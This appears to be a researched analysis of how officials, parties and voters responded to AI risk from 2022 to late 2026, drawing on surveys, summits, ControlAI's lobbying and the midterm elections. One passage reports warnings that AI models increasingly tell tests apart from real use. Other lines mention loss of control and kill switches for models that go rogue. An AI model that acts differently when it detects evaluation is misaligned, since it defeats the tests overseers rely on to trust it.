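Surveys show what officials believe, but not which presentation led them to believe it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
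| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose 18 points, about three times what chance could easily produce. Between the surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the wave of public warnings began, so officials were reacting to much of the same news as everyone else. Officials mostly expected dangers that were less than catastrophic, with 83% across both surveys expecting more surveillance and 69% more misinformation.

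Many officials also felt poorly informed about AI. Among Hatz and colleagues' respondents, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about it, and 30% felt adequately informed. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), conducted by YouGov, 44% of the British members of Parliament surveyed were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. People who feel uninformed may be more open to the first presentation of AI risk they hear, but neither survey tested this.

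In Jacobson and colleagues' survey from late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, 73% of the state legislators who responded already called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. But fewer than 2% of the 7,355 legislators invited responded. They resembled legislators as a whole in most recorded characteristics, such as gender and length of service, but people who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

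Newer surveys cover federal policymakers but measure their views on regulation, not their level of worry. *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), by the consultancy Penta, reports that 51% of 2,060 policymakers, senior staff and "key opinion formers" placed AI among the three areas most in need of additional federal regulation. Cryptocurrency was next, at 34%. HillFaith's *Hill Staff Views* found that 57% of the congressional aides it surveyed wanted a mix of state and federal rules, with almost identical support in both parties.

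These surveys had different respondents and questions, so they can't show whether American officials became less worried by early 2025 or gave other matters priority.

### Admitting uncertainty

Advisers also have to decide how much doubt to express. The 96 experts who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that progress before 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may lock in ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

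Stating disagreement probably makes the report more credible, because it let people with very different views contribute without endorsing each other's forecasts. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical, and both Chinese and Western experts took part. Officials therefore can't easily dismiss it as the work of one camp. Despite this range of contributors, the report does not have every government's support. The United States backed the first edition but is missing from the second edition's list of countries that nominated experts.

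The effect on action is more doubtful, because ministers can quote the disagreements to justify waiting or the possible severity to justify acting. Kyle did the latter when he used the 2025 report to justify studying risks from models themselves, although he acknowledged that nobody yet knew the full extent of those risks. But research is a modest response, and he might not have been willing to restrict a company under the same uncertainty.

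*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises points on which AI researchers agree. This gives governments a clear list of research to fund. But a reader who sees only these points may overestimate how much scientists agree about AI risk in general, and the hardest policy choices often depend on questions they dispute.

In a foreword to the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw draws attention to "if-then" commitments, under which a company adds specified safeguards if tests find a dangerous ability. People who disagree about when tests will find one can still support the same commitment. But these commitments depend on reliable tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

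Researchers could send officials the same findings with and without the disagreements about them, then measure how much the officials trust the report and what they are willing to do. Officials may be more willing to act on the version they trust less.

### What direct briefings have achieved

Since late 2024, ControlAI has briefed British parliamentarians individually about the risk of extinction from AI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that 125 of them had signed ControlAI's campaign statement by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings and with about three full-time staff working on the outreach. lgonza and a co-author call this one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British history. They disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft.

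The signatures are evidence of support, but it isn't obvious what the signatories support. The statement notes that scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised. Someone could sign mainly because of the second or third point. ControlAI has since begun to argue for a prohibition on superintelligence, as *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026) explains, but a signature on the earlier statement does not show support for that.

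ControlAI may have succeeded partly because it presents AI as a security threat, a description British officials had already accepted. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) describes how Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, is leading ControlAI's campaign in those terms.

According to lgonza, about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That is a high rate for cold outreach, but politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 signatories presumably signed without being persuaded in a meeting. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* says that recruitment became easier after 40 to 50 people had joined, because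 supporters introduced their colleagues. These introductions plausibly helped, but AI's growing prominence in the news may have helped too.

ControlAI's campaign compares less favourably with others if only members of the House of Commons are counted. Of its signatories, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and the other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. ControlAI therefore recruited about 46 members of the Commons in 16 months, while the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on European Union membership, recruited 87 in about a year. The People's Pledge had experienced political insiders and a much more familiar cause, so ControlAI's result is still notable.

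There is good evidence that ControlAI has influenced what Parliament discusses. Two debates in the House of Lords followed its briefings, and it helped draft an amendment that 11 MPs co-sponsored in March 2026. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it by the time of lgonza's assessment. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reports that the government still maintained that existing rules were sufficient after more than 100 parliamentarians had called for binding ones. ControlAI had mostly reached people outside government, whereas the industry had 314 meetings about AI with ministers in the science and technology department from late 2024 to the end of 2025, by lgonza's count.

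ControlAI makes similar claims about its work abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group with bringing about a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament and reports that it briefed more than 90 American congressional offices. ControlAI staff testified in Canada, which shows that it had access, but the committees might have held hearings on AI anyway.

Random assignment would provide much better evidence. The political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 members of a southern American state legislature, as he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator, so he could compare support for a bill among those who had and had not been briefed on it. ControlAI could choose at random whom to invite to briefings first, then compare the speeches and votes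 of both groups before inviting the rest. If supporters recruited colleagues from the second group in the meantime, the comparison would understate the effect of the briefings.

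## Whether politicians follow voters or lead them

Politicians' attention to AI risk rose with public concern in 2023 but did not stay high. By February 2025, governments were competing to attract AI investment, although about half of American adults were still more concerned than excited about AI. Either politicians were responding to something other than voters, or they had concluded that voters' worry would not hurt them politically.

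### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the European Union signed a declaration warning that people could misuse advanced AI or lose control of it. Several countries then founded institutes to test AI models, and a second summit took place in Seoul.

The third meeting, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, had a new name, the AI Action Summit, and different priorities. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) quotes the American vice president, JD Vance, as saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. The European Commission promised €50 billion for AI infrastructure, and companies promised another €150 billion over five years, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust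 and safety* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron said Europe would simplify its rules.

The forecaster Wildeford (2025) points out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the final declaration also left out Bletchley's warnings about misuse and loss of control. The United States and Britain both refused to sign it. A British spokesperson complained that the text did too little to address national security, so Britain's refusal was not a rejection of safety.

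These changes in priorities don't show that officials had stopped worrying. *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit*, by the British polling firm Public First, notes that governments were still paying for research into the dangers advanced AI could pose to national security.

### Why governments changed course

President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and quickly revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. His election explains much of the American position but not the summit's theme, because France had chosen the name and planned the agenda before he took office. Public First argues that governments had been changing their approach almost since Bletchley, so the new administration probably accelerated a change already under way.

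Competition with China, as an explanation, has a similar problem with timing. Rob Reich of Stanford attributes the new mood to French ambition, the movement for open-source AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. But DeepSeek drew wide attention only weeks before the summit. The wider rivalry between the United States and China is much older, and both countries signed the Bletchley declaration despite it.

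Economic weakness is a better explanation for Europe, where governments wanted growth and AI seemed to offer it. Public First adds that the benefits had become clearer as more people used AI at work, although some of its evidence comes from research it carried out with Microsoft and Google. Economic weakness is a less convincing explanation for the United States, whose economy was growing much faster than Europe's.

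Lobbying can change a bill's contents, as it did in California, but companies increased their spending both as government attention fell and as it returned. Lobbyists may have had more success in 2024 and 2025 because ministers already wanted growth.

AI influenced hardly anyone's vote in 2024, so governments could drop the subject at little electoral risk. But its low priority among voters doesn't explain why they would drop it, because AI had not been a leading issue for voters in 2023 either, when governments did act.

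The absence of a visible disaster may also have mattered. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalls that AI resembled the latest consumer app to people who looked only at what it could do at the time, and that most policymakers were hard to persuade. He writes that safety advocates, including his own company, concentrated on modest measures such as transparency laws because nothing more seemed possible. Some of the apparent lack of political interest may therefore reflect how little advocates asked for. However, there had been no disaster before Bletchley either. ChatGPT's novelty may have made extreme risks seem urgent for a while, and then worn off.

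The return of attention to safety in 2026 helps narrow the explanations. Trump was still president, the rivalry with China continued and companies were lobbying more than ever, so none of these can have been enough to keep safety off the agenda. The main differences in 2026 were alarming incidents, new warnings and greater voter anger about data centres. The earlier change most plausibly happened because the hope of growth gave governments a reason to turn away from safety, and low salience let them do so with little political risk. The table suggests how researchers could test each explanation more directly.

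| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| New US administration | Drafts of the Paris declaration and ministers' speeches changed after the November 2024 election, not before |
| Competition with China | Countries that hoped to build their own leading AI companies changed more than countries that did not |
| Weak economies | Slow-growing countries changed earlier and further than fast-growing ones |
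| Lobbying | Officials who met companies most often changed their positions most, and on the points the companies had raised |
| Low salience | Politicians continued to press for safety in places where voters ranked AI higher |
| No visible disaster | Attention rose after incidents even where voters' views had not changed |

### How highly voters rank AI

Public concern puts pressure on politicians only if voters act on it and politicians know about it. A senator whose voters dislike AI but choose candidates based on the cost of living loses few votes by ignoring AI. A senator who wrongly believes that voters want faster development may ignore their concern even when doing so loses votes.

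The strictest test of salience is to ask people for their single most important issue without giving them a list. In an October 2026 poll by *The New York Times* and Siena, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote, while 22% named the economy. AI tied for 19th place. In a separate poll of battleground states, the figure was higher but still under 1%. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

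AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground poll, but if each issue gets less than 1% of the answers (fewer than 15 people in a poll of 1,500), their order is mostly luck. A question that allows only one answer also understates AI's influence, because someone who fears that AI will eliminate their job or raise their power bill may answer "the economy".

A small group can still matter if its members care enough. Brad Carson of the super PAC network Public First argues that politicians win by "stitching together intense voters", and Hashim and colleagues compare AI with abortion and gun safety. However, if 0.5% of voters switched from one candidate to the other because of AI, the margin would change by only one percentage point. Even that assumes they all want the same thing, and some people who rank AI first may want faster development.

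A president can be free to act against majority opinion when voters give an issue little weight. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. In a December poll by Navigator Research, supporters of more regulation outnumbered opponents by 48 points. Trump still signed his order against state AI laws that month, and the Senate had already rejected a ban on such laws almost unanimously. He may have judged that few people would base their vote on the issue, or that the policy was worth losing votes over.

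### What congressional staff know about voters

Members of Congress depend on their staff to tell them what voters think, and staff can be badly wrong. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior congressional staff to estimate how many of their constituents supported policies such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. They compared the answers with estimates based on large public surveys. Staff systematically misjudged their constituents' views, partly because they assumed others shared their own. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made less accurate estimates.

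The study took place before the AI boom, and only a small share of the staff contacted took part, so it can't show whether offices misjudge opinion on AI. But it suggests that a company's lobbying could also influence a legislator by giving the office a misleading idea of what voters want, without changing the legislator's own view of AI.

Staff seem to have judged the salience of AI correctly. Hardly any of those in Punchbowl News' April survey expected AI to be among voters' main issues that November, and the October polls suggest they were right. They may have been less prepared for how strongly people felt about data centres. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* cites the journalist Astead Herndon, who examined why the backlash took both parties by surprise. Opposition to local data centres had more than doubled in about a year in Change Research's polls, so an office relying on an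 old poll would have underestimated it.

Researchers could test whether legislators fail to follow public opinion on AI mainly because they don't know what voters want or because voters give the issue little weight. They would ask legislative staff to estimate how many constituents want strict AI regulation, tell a randomly chosen half of the offices the true figure, and compare what the two groups of legislators do. If the correction made no difference, the legislators probably either don't expect voters to act on their opinion or have stronger reasons to ignore it.

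### How party leaders could change voters' minds

Politicians can also influence voters through party cues. If they do, Democratic and Republican voters' views on AI should diverge once their leaders take different sides on it.

They did move in opposite directions. The table's figures for the question on concern come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* and the newer Pew survey that Roser describes. Its figures on confidence in AI to act in the public interest come from the National AI Opinion Monitor.

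| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | Summer 2023 | 46% | 59% | 52% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 52% |
| Confident in AI (Monitor) | Late 2024 | 56% | 45% | 46% |
| Confident in AI (Monitor) | July 2026 | 44% | 56% | 46% |

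Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose by 10 percentage points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans, while the total stayed at 52%. The changes cancelled out because the two groups, in which Pew includes independents who lean towards each party, are roughly equal in size and make up most adults. Pew published the 2026 figures that September in an analysis that also found Democrats had become more worried than Republicans about AI's effect on jobs.

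The Monitor's total looks odd at first, because in late 2024 it was 10 points below the Democratic figure and only 1 point above the Republican one. People outside the two parties must have been much less confident. If Democrats, Republicans and everyone else each made up a third of the sample, the confidence of that last group, *x*, would be:

- late 2024: (56 + 45 + *x*) ÷ 3 = 46, so *x* = 37%
- July 2026: (44 + 56 + *x*) ÷ 3 = 46, so *x* = 38%

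On that assumption, independents' confidence hardly changed, while the party whose supporters had been more confident became the less confident one. At least 4% of all adults would have lost confidence and nearly 4% would have gained it, leaving the total unchanged. The real numbers could be much higher, since people within each party may also have moved in opposite directions. In the Axios Harris poll that The Washington Times (2026) reports, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, even though other surveys found Democrats as a group growing more negative.

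Party cues are a plausible cause of the reversal. After he returned to office, Trump promoted AI and cut federal oversight of it. The Washington Times reports that Democrats and Republicans rated AI companies about equally in 2024, but the gap between their ratings of OpenAI grew from 1 point to 12 by 2026. On the Democratic side, Senator Bernie Sanders and the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called for regulation and public ownership, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*.

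However, some of the change came before the parties had a clear dispute over AI. Concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while a Democrat was president. The later changes may also have had little to do with what leaders said about AI. People tend to trust the government more when their own party controls it, and their confidence that AI will serve the public depends partly on who supervises it. Trump's election alone could therefore have led Democrats to conclude that AI had become more dangerous. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

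People also change parties. Suppose the two parties began with equal numbers, and a fifth of Republicans, all of whom lacked confidence in AI, then became Democrats. Confidence would rise from 45% to 56% among the remaining Republicans and fall from 56% to 47% among Democrats, although nobody had changed their mind about AI. It is implausible that so many people switched in less than two years and that all of them lacked confidence in AI, but less switching could still explain part of the reversal.

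The Monitor's middle survey could show when the parties crossed over. A better test of whether politicians lead voters would be to interview the same people before and after a leader takes a position, or to show randomly chosen voters the same AI policy with Trump's name, a Democrat's name or no name attached.

### Why both parties still want regulation

The reversal in confidence did not produce a similar split over regulation. Rutgers reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the Monitor's 2026 survey wanted AI strictly regulated. Among all adults, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation.

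One reason is that support for regulation depends only partly on pessimism. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 83% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. If the 11-point rise in Republican confidence had moved 11% of Republicans from the first group to the second, Republican support for more regulation would have fallen by 4.4 points (11% of the 40-point gap). The true effect was probably smaller, because few people change their views that much.

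Annenberg nevertheless found a much larger party gap than the Monitor did. In its survey, 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little, compared with 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. Question wording may explain much of the difference. The Monitor asked how AI should be regulated, while Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done. Some Republicans may have been reluctant to criticise an administration they supported.

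Party loyalty influenced answers much more when the question named politicians. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and 73% of Democrats but 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey, but it shows how quickly the subject could divide voters if each party's leaders backed a different law.

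Specific safety measures have so far attracted almost equal support from both parties. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) describes a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of voters in each party supported compulsory safety tests before release, and 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported an off switch. The high totals deserve some distrust because the institute campaigns for such measures and few people would object to an off switch that seems to have no drawbacks. The similarity between the parties is less doubtful, since both answered the same questions.

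### The response to the warnings of September 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned and company heads called for a slowdown, Trump wrote a post denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. If Republican voters took their views mainly from him, they should then have become less worried. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) provides a baseline from a *Politico* poll that ended on 15 September, around the time of his post, in which 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. In a YouGov poll a few days later, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious, but the question was different, so the two polls can't show whether Trump had changed anyone's mind.

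Some Republican politicians moved away from Trump instead. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI", and Senator Susan Collins of Maine called for a balance between promise and risk. A group funded by Trump attacked a Colorado Democrat for supporting data centres while Trump was defending them. Vance took a softer line than the president, but told companies that if they were building "Frankenstein" they should stop rather than ask the government for rules.

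Rogers and Collins were both in close races, which suggests that they were following voters. But they could also have been responding directly to the warnings, as many people outside politics did. A better test would compare Republicans in close races with those in safe seats, who heard the same warnings but had less to fear from voters.

Republican voters may have given Republican politicians room to disagree with Trump. Competition with China had been one of the main arguments for putting safety second, but in a September poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% of Americans wanted to slow AI development to make it safe, even if China got ahead as a result. However, the question assumed that slowing down would make AI safe, and a politician would have to defend the policy without that guarantee.

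The White House soon changed its approach too. By 9 October it had created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee on energy and commerce, said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on risks from cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, and asked an official to set up a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

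Either the approaching election or the summer's incidents would explain that timing, since the incidents gave security officials their own reasons to act. Commissioning a report is also an easy way to respond to worried voters. Records of when officials first proposed the body would help separate these explanations, because a plan from before September could not have been a reaction to that month's polls.

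### Whether AI decided votes in the midterms

In the last days before the election, AI safety groups argued that AI was changing votes. Industry-backed groups replied that people did not dislike AI enough to change their vote, and that safety advocates were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. Hashim, Irwin and Ford concluded in their October article that AI was having a small but meaningful effect, mainly by adding to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills.

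Their best evidence for an effect is what campaigns did. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House, mentioned AI or data centres in its published messages for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. One Montana advertisement featured the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction.

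Campaigns have strong reasons to choose arguments that work, so their choices are more informative about voters' views than claims by advocacy groups. But campaign consultants can misjudge voters, just as congressional staff do. Many of the messages also attacked Republicans for supporting tax breaks for data-centre developers. A voter who disliked those tax breaks may have been angry about public money going to rich companies without having any particular opinion of AI.

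The scale of the result suggests that broader causes mattered more. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might have won as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. A swing that large reached many places where AI had hardly come up in the campaign. Rogers and Collins lost despite distancing themselves from Trump on AI, although they might have lost by more if they had defended his position. Hashim judged that AI had not decided most people's votes, except in some local races and on ballot measures.

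An experiment could measure how much a candidate's position on AI affects voters' support. Researchers would show voters pairs of invented candidates whose party, economic policies and views on AI varied at random, then ask which candidate they preferred. To estimate the effect on actual votes in 2026, they could compare the swing between places with a dispute over a data centre and similar places without one. That comparison couldn't fully separate the effect of views on AI from that of anger over local costs.

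### What the result changed

Elections can change AI policy even when voters are thinking about something else. People who voted Democratic because of prices also helped elect legislators who had called AI regulation a priority. In that case policy changes because the new majority has different priorities from the old one, and politicians neither follow voters' views on AI nor change them.

Hashim, who openly favours stronger rules, expects Congress to pass a law on advanced AI in early 2027. With 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Hashim also expects members to be less afraid of the industry's money after the candidates it backed did badly. But Trump would still have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. Democrats had also not agreed on a single bill, and several were promoting rival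 plans before the election.

Legislators moved quickly in the weeks after the vote. By 20 November, California had unveiled proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI that she had developed with the Republican Jay Obernolte before the election. The new version added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that can improve itself and set a federal minimum standard for AI laws. Such a standard would normally leave states free to go further, unlike the ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025.
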